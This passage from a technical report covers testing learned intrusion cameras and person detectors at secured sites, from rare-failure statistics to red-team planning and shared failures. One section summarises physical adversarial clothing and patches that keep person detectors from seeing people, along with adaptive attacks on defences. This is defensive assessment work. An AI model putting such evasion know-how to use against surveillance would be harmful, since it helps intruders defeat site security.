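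*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren and Corso, 2020) gives two reasons for finding the most likely failure. It shows engineers something they can fix, and its probability is an upper bound on the probability of any other failure. The bound is weak because it applies to each failure separately, not to their total. If the most likely failure has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 others that are nearly as likely would add up to a miss rate of about 1 percent. The search also may not have found the most likely failure. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that searches of this kind tend to settle on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

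Such a search can find conditions that cause failures. In an early driving experiment, Cho and Behl (2020), in *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning*, let a learning program control the conditions in a driving simulator. The program found that dense fog disabled the car's perception module, so the car stopped in the middle of driving. This is useful, but the program set the fog, and the experiment did not measure how often such fog occurs on real roads.

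### Failures the simulator lacks

A simulator that makes every lens clean will never produce a miss caused by a dirty one, whichever method the tester uses. Weighting the results cannot correct for this, because a dirty lens has zero probability in the simulator.

The simulator's error also has to be smaller than the miss rate it is used to support. Suppose a site compares 60 live crossings with their simulated copies and the results agree every time. By the zero-miss rule, this supports agreement on at least 95 percent of crossings, so in up to 5 percent of crossings the camera could still miss an intruder that the simulator shows as detected. A simulated miss rate of 0.0001 is then very weak evidence about the camera's real miss rate. Showing agreement to within 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 live crossings without a disagreement, and a site that could run that many would have little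 need for the simulator.

### Accelerated tests of self-driving cars

The best-known use of importance sampling on a system of this complexity is in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023), which tested driving software among simulated cars. Most of the surrounding cars behaved like recorded human drivers, but at selected moments a neural network made one of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. Each crash was then weighted by the probability of the other cars' manoeuvres in normal traffic divided by their probability in the test.

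The difficulty was training the network, because almost nothing that happens in ordinary traffic carries information about crashes. Feng and colleagues removed the uncritical moments from the training data, more than 99 percent of them in the highway experiments, and trained only on the rest. They then counted the tests needed for a 90 percent confidence interval that reached 30 percent either side of the crash rate:

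| Test | Plain sampling | Accelerated | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100-fold |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940-fold |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400-fold |
| Real car on a highway track, virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 | 160,000-fold |
| Real car on an urban track, virtual traffic | 21 million | 117 | 180,000-fold |

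On the two-lane highway, the software crashed in 3.2 of every 1,000 accelerated tests, compared with 1.6 of every 10 million plain ones, so each crash in an accelerated test counted on average as one twenty-thousandth of a crash. The strongest part of the work is that Feng and colleagues checked the weighted results against 234 million plain simulations, and the two agreed. Nobody drove the 25 million plain tests on the track, so the largest savings were calculated rather than measured.

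One of their side experiments should worry anyone who wants to copy the method. When the network trained on data from its own evolving behaviour, the weighted estimate came out too low, even though much more frequent crashes in the test environment made the training look successful. They avoided this by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed policy. They could recognise the error because they had plain simulations to compare with, which a tester with a rarer failure or a slower simulator wouldn't have.

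The same Michigan group has since built the method into a proposed safety test by an independent examiner. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines predefined scenarios with accelerated driving in simulated traffic, which is meant to uncover unsafe events that nobody has listed. The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. Over about 3,500 simulated laps, it crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, roughly a thousand times the rate of an average human driver.

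For a crash rate that high, plain simulation would have reached Feng's precision in about 10,000 miles, so the test is little evidence of how many miles the method saves. It was more useful for finding faults. In one roundabout, a particular position of another car made the software replan its path and get stuck, and the developers fixed the problem after the researchers reported it. Liu and colleagues also checked their simulated traffic against five years of Michigan crash data, and it produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the real data.

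For an assessor with a camera, the main limitation is that Feng and colleagues bypassed perception and gave the driving software the true positions of all objects. They ran their tests in daytime, in sunny or cloudy weather. The rare events were other drivers' manoeuvres, for which there are large collections of recorded behaviour. A camera's misses depend on how a person looks in the picture, and no comparable record of intruders exists. Feng and colleagues also left out the effects of weather, which they thought could be added with enough natural data.

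Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, also reduce the number of tests, choosing 118 of about 56,000 recorded 15-second driving segments. They chose segments that cover both unusual and ordinary situations, and weighted each one so that the weighted set resembles the whole collection. They estimate a system's risk relative to human drivers by comparing its weighted failures with the human crash rate. As a check, they scored the human drivers on the same 118 segments. The relative risk should have been 1, and the estimate was 1.18, with a 95 percent interval from 0.44 to 3.14.

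The estimated risk depends heavily on the weights. Two hypothetical systems each fail five of the 118 cases, but one is estimated at 0.0001 times the human risk, because its failures are in situations that rarely occur on the road, and the other at about 14 times. Weighting situations by how often they occur makes sense for traffic, since other drivers don't search for the situations in which a car fails. An intruder might, and failures like the first system's five, which add almost nothing to the estimated road risk, could then be the most important results of the test.

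### Conditions nobody listed

A tester cannot assign probabilities to conditions that nobody has thought of, but can estimate how often new ones will turn up. The method, Good-Turing estimation, comes from Alan Turing's work on breaking the Enigma code in the Second World War, which I. J. Good later published. If the tester has run n trials and f₁ types of failure have occurred exactly once, then

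chance that the next trial shows a new type ≈ f₁ / n

Suppose the tester of camera 1 stages 200 crossings at random hours over a year and the camera misses 20. The tester attributes nine misses to glare from wet ground, five to moving shadows, three to heavy rain, and one each to steam, a spider's web across the lens, and snow stuck to the lens. Three causes occurred only once in 200 crossings, so the estimate is that about 1.5 percent (3/200) of future crossings will show a type of failure that the tester has not yet seen.

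Three of the 200 crossings failed from a cause that occurred only once. Each of those failures would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 199 crossings, and no other failure would have been.

The estimate would be zero if no type had occurred exactly once. That is too optimistic, so the tester also needs an upper bound. As long as conditions stay the same, the chance of a new type can only fall during testing, because each type found is no longer new. The zero-miss rule therefore applies to a run of crossings without a new type. If the tester decides beforehand where the run starts, 299 such crossings support the claim that the chance of a new type is below 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

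Testers usually prefer to look at results as they come in and stop when satisfied, which invalidates that calculation. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, solve this with an imaginary gambler who bets that the chance of a new type is below a chosen limit. The gambler's capital grows slightly with every trial that shows nothing new and shrinks with every new type. The method averages over many starting points and bet sizes, and the tester may stop when the capital reaches 20 times the original stake, which gives 95 percent confidence that the chance is below the limit.

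They tried it on about 5,000 recorded sessions of AI coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 types. Showing that the chance of a new type was below 10 percent took 3,045 sessions on average. A camera with only a few ways to fail would need far fewer trials, but the tester doesn't know beforehand how many ways there are.

Both the estimate and the bound assume that future trials resemble past ones. Li and colleagues describe the problem as hopeless if the chance of a new failure can change arbitrarily between trials, because the past provides no information. Their experiment satisfied the assumption because every session came from one fixed pool. At a site, crossings staged only in summer provide no evidence about detection in snow, and the count of trials restarts with each new model version. Li and colleagues allow the tester to oversample some conditions, such as foggy nights,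 provided that the ratio between the test frequency and the natural frequency is known and has an upper limit.

The estimate also depends on how the tester sorts the failures into types. If the web and the snow both count as "covered lens", that type has occurred twice, only the steam remains as a type seen once, and the estimate drops from 1.5 to 0.5 percent. This is a weakness with a learned sensor, because the tester often has to guess the cause of a miss. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the fixes already in place would not have dealt with it. Whichever rule the tester uses, it should be recorded in the written test plan.

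### Conditions an adversary chooses

Software testers have used Good-Turing estimation to judge how likely an attacker is to find a flaw the testers missed. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) assumes that the attacker has similar or fewer resources than the tester and a search tool no more efficient than the tester's. The estimate does not apply to an attacker who searches harder or knows something the tester doesn't, and an assessor cannot rule out such an intruder.

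Search methods can establish that a failure exists. If adaptive stress testing finds a simulated situation in which camera 1 misses a person, and the camera then misses a live person in the same situation, the failure is real whatever distribution of conditions is assumed. But the miss rate from a search is easy to misread. Suppose a search runs 10,000 simulated crossings and 400 are misses, nearly all of them variations on one situation. The 4 percent miss rate reflects how strongly the search concentrated on that situation, and a more efficient search of the same camera might have produced 40 percent. Weighting the misses by their natural probability might give 1 in 10,000, which is the right figure for an intruder who doesn't choose the conditions, but not for one who knows about the weakness and could use it every time.

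*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes measuring what share of all possible situations is dangerous, which avoids the need for probabilities. For an intrusion sensor, such a share would not be the probability that an intruder gets through, and it would depend on the units used to describe the situations. Suppose a camera watches a zone from 10 to 100 metres away and misses everyone beyond 50 metres. It fails over 56 percent of the zone measured in metres, but only 11 percent measured by the person's height in pixels, which is inversely proportional to distance.

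Once a failure is confirmed, the assessor can treat the situation that produced it as a separate test condition. Live crossings in that situation give a P_S with a confidence bound, which goes into the data library beside the values for other ways of crossing. The IAEA's sample data similarly list separate values for people with and without tools. For camera 1, the library would hold a P_S of 0.18 for an intruder who waits for a wet night, next to the average of 0.90. The choice between them in the path analysis depends on whether the adversary in the design basis threat could know about the weakness and could wait for the right conditions.

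A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than one that finds a failure, because it shows only that one method found none with one simulator and a limited number of trials. Red-team testing, in which people act as the adversary against the real system, at least does not depend on a simulator.

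## Testing against an adversary who chooses the approach

Camera 1 detects 90 percent of intruders who arrive at a random hour and 18 percent of those who wait for a wet night. An assessor who wants a single P_D for the camera has to decide which type of intruder it applies to. Some specialists doubt that any fixed probability can describe an adversary who chooses the conditions, and their reasons affect how a site should test and what it can conclude from the results.

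### The lowest value for a stated threat

In security practice, each adversary tactic has its own P_D. Byrum and colleagues give the example of an entry point that an adversary could pass by force (attacking the guards), by stealth (hiding in a vehicle) or by deceit (using a forged or stolen badge). The IAEA recommends that performance tests cover every defeat method and tactic in the threat statement, and that assessors build a library of defeat methods and revise it whenever the equipment or the threat changes.

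The advantage of this approach is that nobody has to predict what the adversary will do. If the lowest P_D on the list is 0.85, an adversary who picks from the list faces a P_D of at least 0.85, even after reading the whole assessment. The site can also test every entry on the list with live crossings.

The weakness is that the list may be incomplete for a learned sensor, and the minimum says nothing about an approach that nobody listed.

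US guidance doesn't always require testing for the minimum either. Under the NRC's weekly option, as Horowitz summarises it, a site may rotate through the vulnerable approaches and accept 50 detections in 52 weeks. If the site divides the weeks among five ways of crossing, including crawling, each gets about ten. A sensor that misses one in five crawlers but detects everyone else would then pass about two times in three.

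The minimum also has to account for the operator, because assessment depends on the tactic too, as Byrum and colleagues note. Suppose a camera alarms on 80 percent of runners and the operator recognises 95 percent of those alarms, so P_D is 0.76. The camera alarms on 95 percent of intruders dressed as maintenance staff, but the operator recognises only 70 percent of those alarms as intrusions, so P_D is about 0.67. An analyst who looked for the lowest P_S would pick the runner and miss that the disguised intruder is less likely to be detected.

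### Claiming that every tactic passes

Suppose a site wants to claim, at 95 percent confidence, that P_S is above 0.90 for each of four tactics: walking, running, crawling on hands and knees, and crawling on the belly. Each tactic has to pass its own test at 95 percent confidence. Statisticians usually make each test stricter when there are several, but this claim needs no correction. The site makes a false claim only if a tactic with a P_S at or below 0.90 passes its test, and such a tactic passes at most 5 percent of the time. The same reasoning applies to the four perfect records in Sandia's DMA tests.

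The opposite procedure, in which the site reports whichever tactic passed, needs a correction. If the detection probability is exactly 0.90 for all four tactics, there is a 16 percent chance that at least one passes a 30-of-30 test.

The demand that all four pass is hard on good sensors. A sensor with a P_S of 0.98 for every tactic has a chance of only 0.98^120, or about 9 percent, of detecting 30 out of 30 in all four tests. Larger tests that allow some misses help a great deal:

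| Test for each tactic | Crossings in total | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 crossings, no misses | 120 | 55% | 9% |
| 46 crossings, one miss allowed | 184 | 77% | 34% |
| 61 crossings, two misses allowed | 244 | 88% | 59% |
| 103 crossings, five misses allowed | 412 | 98% | 93% |

A site that plans 30 crossings for each tactic should therefore expect to fail, even with a sensor it would be happy to own.

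The lowest of the four measured rates is also a poor estimate of the true minimum. If all four tactics have a P_S of 0.90 and each gets 30 crossings, the lowest measured rate will average about 0.84, because chance usually puts at least one of the four below 0.90. Leaving out a tactic can make the estimate too high, because the minimum over the tested tactics is never lower than the minimum over all the tactics available to the adversary. More crossings reduce the first error but not the second, which shrinks only if someone identifies the missing tactic and tests it.

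### Probabilities that respond to the defence

A sharper objection comes from the debate about terrorism risk. The US Department of Homeland Security has used a formula that multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by its consequences. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that the formula can misdirect spending on protection. Its defenders, led by Barry Ezell, replied that every probability depends on the assessor's current knowledge, so estimating the chance of an attack is no different in principle from estimating the chance of an earthquake.

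Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that an attacker, unlike an earthquake, can use the risk analysis. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the site may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. The middle attack then becomes the most likely, which makes the original ranking wrong.

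In another of their examples, the chance that an attack succeeds may vary from day to day, and a patient attacker waits until it is high enough. Suppose a camera's miss rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20 percent each night, and the intruder knows each night's rate in advance. An intruder who comes regardless of the rate faces an average P_S of 0.90. One who insists on a miss rate of at least 15 percent waits about four nights and faces 0.825, and one who insists on at least 19 percent waits about 20 nights and faces 0.805. The camera is the same in all three cases, so a probability "given an attack" is undefined until the assessment specifies how long the attacker is willing to wait.

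Brown and Cox then show how an attacker's research can change which defense is best. Attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B has 60 percent. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one, which cuts its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. Under conventional analysis, the defender expects attack B and protects only against that. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't. Protecting against B alone then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while protecting lightly against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The defender's probabilities were accurate, but they reflected only what the attacker knew before the research.

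Ezell objected that intelligence analysts do take account of what terrorists know. Brown and Cox point out in their reply, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that correlations between the factors, which the formula ignores, can reverse its rankings. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) was more favourable. It found it philosophically suitable to treat risk as some function of threat, vulnerability and consequences, which is a weaker claim than that risk is their product. Byrum and colleagues, who write about nuclear plants, accept that the framework "does not mathematically hold for security risk".

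The objection is strongest against the probability of attack, but a vulnerability assessment never uses that probability because P_I and P_E are both conditional on an attack. The objection also invalidates any P_S that averages over conditions the intruder can choose. It is much weaker against a P_S for one tactic in one condition. An intruder who crawls through camera 1's zone on a wet night has the same chance of detection as the test crawlers, whatever led the intruder to crawl there, provided that the test crawlers resemble the intruder.

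Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which is close to existing security practice. The defender lists all the probabilities the attacker might reasonably act on and chooses the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. For a single camera, this means using the lowest P_S. Unlike in existing practice, the list also covers probabilities based on anything the adversary might learn before the attack, such as which nights are bad for the camera.

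### Detection probability as the value of a game

Game theory treats the site's choice and the intruder's choice together. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, Cox recommended models of this general kind, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one.

Suppose camera 1 can run in two modes and the intruder has two approaches. The entries are invented detection probabilities:

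| | Approach A | Approach B |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Mode 2 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

If the camera always runs in mode 1, an informed intruder uses approach B and faces a detection probability of 0.60. If it always runs in mode 2, the intruder uses A and faces 0.70. But the site can also choose the mode at random each night, using mode 1 with probability q. The detection probability is then 0.70 + 0.25q for approach A and 0.90 − 0.30q for approach B. Both equal 0.79 when q is 0.36. At that q, the intruder cannot get below 0.79 with either approach, and by randomising between A and B the intruder can keep the site from getting above it. This figure is called the value of the game. *Inspection Game with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities* (2024), which places sensors on utility networks such as gas and water pipes, relies on John von Neumann's proof that every two-player game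 has exactly one value if one side's gain is the other's loss and each side has a finite number of choices.

Others have applied the idea to moving sensors. In *A Unified Framework for Joint Sensor Placement and Scheduling for Intrusion Detection* (2026), the defender randomises which way the sensors point, the intruder chooses a path, and the payoff is the probability of a missed detection. According to *Network Inspection Using Heterogeneous Sensors for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (2023), moving sensors regularly makes the attacker less certain and generally improves protection.

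The improvement depends on secrecy, as the two-mode camera shows:

| What the intruder knows | Always mode 2 | Random mode |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and picks an approach by tossing a coin | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| All four probabilities and how often the site uses each mode | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| All of that, and tonight's mode | 0.70 | 0.66 |

If an intruder can find out which mode is in use that night, the site does better to stay in mode 2 than to randomise. The same camera's detection probability therefore ranges from 0.66 to 0.80, depending on how the site runs it and what the intruder has learned.

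Standard game theory assumes that both sides know the payoff table, but adversarial risk analysis does not. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) lists applications to convoy routes, piracy and drones, and *Insider threat modeling* (2019) presents the method as a way to fix weaknesses in both game theory and conventional risk analysis. The defender assigns probabilities to what they don't know about the attacker, works out what each possible attacker would do, and chooses the defence that does best on average. For the two-mode camera, randomising is the better choice as long as the chance that the intruder knows tonight's mode is below about 71 percent. This calculation is useful, but it again relies on a judgement about the adversary's knowledge, which Brown and Cox distrust.

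A game model also requires the site to measure all four entries in the table, and the game's value is a safe lower bound only if all four confidence bounds hold at once. This claim needs a correction, unlike the claim that every tactic passes. Testing each entry at 98.75 percent confidence gives at least 95 percent confidence that all four bounds hold. Both papers on moving sensors also multiply the miss probabilities of different sensors or assume that detections are independent, which is doubtful when the sensors run the same model.

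### Person detectors and prepared intruders

Researchers on adversarial robustness study inputs designed to make a model fail, and they have the least faith in averages. An attacker can search by computer for whatever the model handles worst, so the success rate in a set of trials depends on how good the search was. Defences that stop known attacks may fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with the defence in mind. These researchers trust only a bound that covers every possible input in a stated set.

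Physical experiments with person detectors support much of this. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) tested a pattern computed to interfere with detection. The researchers printed it on cloth and had the cloth made into shirts and trousers. Two people wore the clothes and turned in circles in front of a camera, and the researchers scored evenly spaced frames from the video. The attack succeeded in a frame if the detector drew no "person" box that overlapped the real person by more than 50 percent. The researchers used adaptive attacks against two of the defences. According to the title, one set of clothes defeated several defences, so a defence that works against some attacks may not protect a site from a pattern designed later.

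*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tested printed patches at several distances, with people facing the camera or turned 30 degrees to either side. Success rates were high for every combination, with 20 trials each. A transferable patch is designed on one detector but also works on others, so keeping the site's own model secret may give little protection.

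These experiments give good reason to doubt that a high average score on ordinary pictures predicts how a detector will do against somebody who has prepared for it. They do not supply a P_S, for three reasons. First, twenty trials are few, and even 20 successes out of 20 would show only that the success rate is at least 86 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Second, the experiment with clothes also counts a frame as a success when the detector finds the person but places the box badly, although that box could still raise an alarm. Third, an alarm depends on a whole crossing, so a pattern that hides somebody in 90 percent of frames is compatible with very different values of P_S, as is a given recall per frame.

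Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) similarly argue in their review, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, that separate frames are not a reliable basis for judging the robustness of surveillance, and that testers have to examine the whole system over time, across sensors and under realistic conditions. They list distance and variation in how cameras process the picture among the gaps in current testing. The practical answer for a site is to stage complete crossings with prepared intruders, using its own camera and alarm rule, if the design basis threat allows an adversary that much preparation.

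### What a certificate guarantees

Certified robustness is an attempt to get out of the race between attacks and defences. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change up to a stated size can alter the model's answer for a particular image. A common method, randomised smoothing, works for a model that labels an image "person" or "no person":

1. The system makes many copies of the image and adds random noise to each, with a standard deviation of σ.
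2. The model labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the answer.
3. If a share p of all possible noisy copies would get the label "person", no change smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can overturn that answer.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values, which range from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). The system estimates p from the copies it has made, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the limit is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.2.

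That is a small change for a picture of a person. A different coat might change 400 pixels by 0.3 in each of the three colours, a change of size √(1,200 × 0.3²), or about 10.4, which is nearly nine times the limit. Stronger noise raises the limit, but it also makes people harder to recognise, so the system misses more of them or raises more nuisance alarms in ordinary conditions.

Another problem is that the certificate covers changes to a recorded image, whereas an intruder changes the scene, which the camera turns into an image through its lens, gain and compression. Nobody has a formula for all the images that a crawling person in an unknown coat could produce. Researchers have extended certificates to some simple physical changes, such as rotation and brightness, and to arbitrary changes within a small patch, but clothing that covers most of the body falls outside these sets. Certificates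 also usually apply to single images, while the alarm depends on a sequence.

A certified score is still an average over a sample of test images. If a model correctly labels 70 percent of those images with a certificate of size 1, no change of that size can push its accuracy on them below 70 percent. But the score doesn't cover a posture that is missing from the sample. At a secured site, a certificate is most relevant to small electronic tampering with the video, and an adversary who can alter the video signal can probably replace it.

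### Where the disagreement lies

None of these schools would defend a P_S of 0.90 for camera 1 against an intruder who can wait for a wet night. They disagree about whether anyone can list the adversary's options and how much credit a site should take for secrecy.

In security practice, officials set the list of approaches to test through the design basis threat. Brown and Cox would extend it to whatever the adversary could learn. Robustness researchers doubt that people can complete such a list for a trained model by reasoning alone, and would replace it with a mathematically defined set. They are right to doubt it, but the sets for which they can prove anything are too small for an intrusion sensor. The remaining option is to search for approaches the sensor detects poorly, as thoroughly as the budget allows, and add them to the list. The lowest P_S on the list is then only the lowest found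 so far, and an untested approach could have a lower one.

A game-theoretic estimate of detection probability can be higher than the minimum over tactics because it accounts for what the intruder doesn't know. In the two-mode example, the game-theoretic estimate is 0.79 and the minimum is 0.70. Using the higher estimate seems reasonable only when it relies on secrets that the site can protect and change, such as tonight's mode. The weaknesses of a commercial person detector are hard to keep secret, because the adversary may be able to buy a copy and test it.

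### The assessment of Deliberate Motion Analytics

The vulnerability assessment of Sandia's Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA), the algorithm that combines several sensors, is an example of an organised search. Sandia discussed DMA's test results with the NRC in July 2024, and the NRC requested the assessment to look for weaknesses that the earlier tests had not revealed. *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm* (Russell, 2025) sets out the procedure.

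The test site is a rough field at Sandia with grass 8 to 15 centimetres high. DMA receives data there from a radar, a lidar and a thermal camera with commercial video analytics. Such analytics usually contain a trained person detector, so this installation is probably a learned sensor even if DMA's own methods are not. The work then proceeds in stages:

1. Baseline tests check that the sensors and the algorithm work. A person walks and runs across the zone at 11 positions, ten metres apart, and testers drag an aluminium sphere across to represent crawling, jumping and rolling. They then record nuisance alarms.
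2. An internal team of Sandia security specialists and DMA's developers hears how the sensors and the algorithm work, thinks of ways to defeat them and tries these in the field. The team repeats the cycle several times.
3. If the developers change the software in response, the baseline tests start again, to check that the change has not made detection or nuisance alarms worse.
4. A team from several agencies goes through the same briefing, discussion and testing. Russell considers the NRC's own security specialists essential, and also invites adversary teams from the Departments of Energy and Defense and staff from other national laboratories.
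5. Sandia reports the results, with a classified appendix if necessary.

For every successful approach, the testers work out whether a sensor or the algorithm was at fault, because a weakness in one sensor may not affect the combined system if another sensor still detects the intruder. People who can't visit may suggest approaches by video conference for the DMA team to carry out, which preserves the variety of ideas but loses their skill in executing them.

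Several features are worth copying. The regulator takes part, the red team knows how the system works, and outsiders follow insiders. The IAEA similarly suggests using an independent adversary team, and notes that sending the same national team to several facilities could make their results more comparable. Sandia's record-keeping is also sensible. Field testers record only "Test 1, detected" or "Test 2, not detected", and the test descriptions are kept separately because a description combined with its result could be classified.

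The baseline tests are the weakest part. Eleven crossings of each type are enough to reveal a broken sensor, but if a software change lowered P_S for runners from 0.99 to 0.90, the system would still detect all 11 runners about 31 percent of the time. Russell acknowledges that a proper performance test would need at least 30 crossings. The sphere is a cautious substitute for a crawling person when testing the radar, since its radar cross-section is 0.07 square metres and Russell estimates 0.1 for someone crawling on their belly, but it does not test the video analytics.

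The assessment also covers only physical intrusion, because the software was still in development and not ready for a cyber assessment. Sandia planned to rewrite the software in a more robust programming language during the same year. The rewritten program will need at least the baseline tests again, and the retest should include the tactics that came closest to succeeding.

The plan scheduled the multi-agency tests for March or April 2026, and Russell's April 2026 slides listed June 2026 as the completion date for the whole assessment. Sandia does not appear to have published the outcome. The planners expected any vulnerabilities to be classified. The small company that wrote the code has no security clearances, so it might have to fix a fault that its staff are not allowed to read about.

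### Turning a search into a reported result

A red team's successes are hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If a team tries 20 ideas once each against a sensor with a P_S of 0.90 for all of them, it will get past the sensor about twice, even though none of the ideas exploits a special weakness. The team should therefore repeat each success with fresh crossings before anyone records it as a tactic with its own P_S. Failures are also hard to interpret, because a team learns as it goes and tends to think along similar lines. Forty failures would put the chance that the next idea works below about 7 percent, at 95 percent confidence, only if the ideas were random draws from a fixed collection.

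A site can still describe the search so that readers know what the result covers. In this invented record for camera 1, one model version and one alarm threshold apply throughout, and assessment is certain, so P_D equals P_S:

| Capability | Knowledge | Search effort | Detected | P_D supported at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person on foot, no equipment, dry weather | Position of the camera | None: the tester prescribed five ways of crossing | 59 of 61 in the worst of the five | 0.90 |
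| Same person, able to wait for weather | Camera is weak on wet nights | None: earlier tests had revealed the weakness | 5 of 30 | 0.07 |
| Same person, ordinary clothing and materials, dry weather | How the system works, and its scores after each attempt | Four people, ten days, 60 ideas | 21 of 30 fresh crossings with the best idea | 0.53 |
| Anyone able to alter the video signal | Any | Not tested | – | None |

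Capability is what the adversary can do and carry, and it should follow the wording of the design basis threat. Most test plans describe the adversary's knowledge in too little detail. A team that sees the model's scores after each attempt has much more information for improving its approach than a team that learns only whether the alarm sounded. A real intruder may get one attempt and no feedback. The description of the search effort should include the number of people, their skills, the time they had and every idea they tried.

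The assessor then uses the lowest P_D among the rows that the design basis threat allows. If these include the row for wet nights, the P_D for camera 1 is 0.07, and the site needs another sensor or extra guards on those nights. If the design basis threat is unclear about whether the adversary may wait for a wet night, the authority that issued it should decide, because a tester or site manager who made that decision would also be choosing the P_D. The row marked "not tested" must stay in the record, or a reader could take 0.07 or 0.53 as the worst case for every kind of adversary.

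## Measuring failures shared by cameras that run one model

A second camera helps on wet nights only if it detects some of the people camera 1 misses. In a common-mode failure, several sensors miss the same intruder for the same reason. Testing each camera separately does not measure how often this happens, because two cameras that each miss one intruder in ten may miss the same people or different ones.

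### What the cameras have in common

Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, study shared failures of digital control systems in nuclear plants. They distinguish the cause of a failure from the coupling mechanism that spreads it to several components. Software fails when a trigger activates a hidden defect. In a person detector, the defect might be poor training on a certain posture, and the trigger an intruder in that posture. The coupling mechanism is then the use of the same model on every camera, and the intruder triggers the same defect in each zone in turn.

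| What cameras share | What can fail together |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Every camera gives low scores to the same postures, clothes or backgrounds |
| Training data | Models with different weights miss people of a kind that was rare in the images |
| Alarm threshold | One change of setting raises the miss rate everywhere |
| Server | An outage or overload delays or stops alarms from all zones |
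| Update channel | A faulty version reaches every camera on the same night |
| Weather and light | All cameras lose contrast at the same time |
| The intruder | The same height, coat and gait appear in every zone |

A dead server is usually the easiest of these failures to notice, because the alarm station also loses its video. A weakness in the model leaves the alarm display looking the same as on a night without intruders.

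### The beta-factor model

One of the oldest ways to put a number on shared failure is the beta-factor model. It splits each camera's miss probability q into a shared part, bq, in which all cameras miss together, and an independent part, (1 − b)q. Two cameras then both miss with probability

P(both miss) = bq + ((1 − b)q)²

For q = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the probability that both cameras miss is 0.02 + 0.08², or about 0.026, compared with 0.01 if they failed independently. A third camera lowers it only to 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 0.021, and adding more cameras cannot bring it below 0.02.

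| Shared fraction b | Two cameras both miss | Three cameras all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Choosing b is difficult because reliability engineers often have too few shared failures on record to estimate it. Instead, they score a system's defences, such as diversity, testing and safety culture, and convert the scores into a value. Shorthill and colleagues started from a scoring table made for hardware, which cannot give a value above 0.3. They extended its range to between 0.001 and 0.999 for software, because redundant parts that run the same program also share its defects. Where there is little diversity, they expect shared failures to outnumber independent ones. A b of 0.2 is therefore probably too low for cameras that run one model.

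They also warn against an older scheme that multiplies 19 scores together, because one strong defence can hide 18 weak ones. If 18 defences are almost worthless, scoring 0.99 each, and one is good, scoring 0.1, the product is 0.083.

Their version of the model allows groups to overlap, which suits a perimeter. Suppose all three cameras run the same model, with a fraction of 0.2, and cameras 1 and 2 also share a lighting circuit, with a fraction of 0.1. Cameras 1 and 2 then both miss with probability 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.07², or about 0.035.

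The model also helps when a site learns that one camera has failed. *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (Bäckström, He and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to treat the remaining components in a plant's safety assessment. Suppose a test intruder gets past camera 1. If the cause was local, such as a branch in front of the lens, the analyst leaves the figures for the other cameras unchanged. If the cause is unknown, the analyst puts the chance of a shared failure at b, which raises the probability that camera 2 would miss that intruder from 0.10 to about 0.26. The most cautious approach is to assume that the other cameras would have missed the intruder too. The site can find out whether camera 2 does by having the same intruder walk on through its zone.

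### Varying difficulty

The beta-factor model treats shared failure as an event that strikes all the cameras at once. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report, explain it by differences in difficulty. They consider programs that different people write to the same specification. For each input, θ is the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs,

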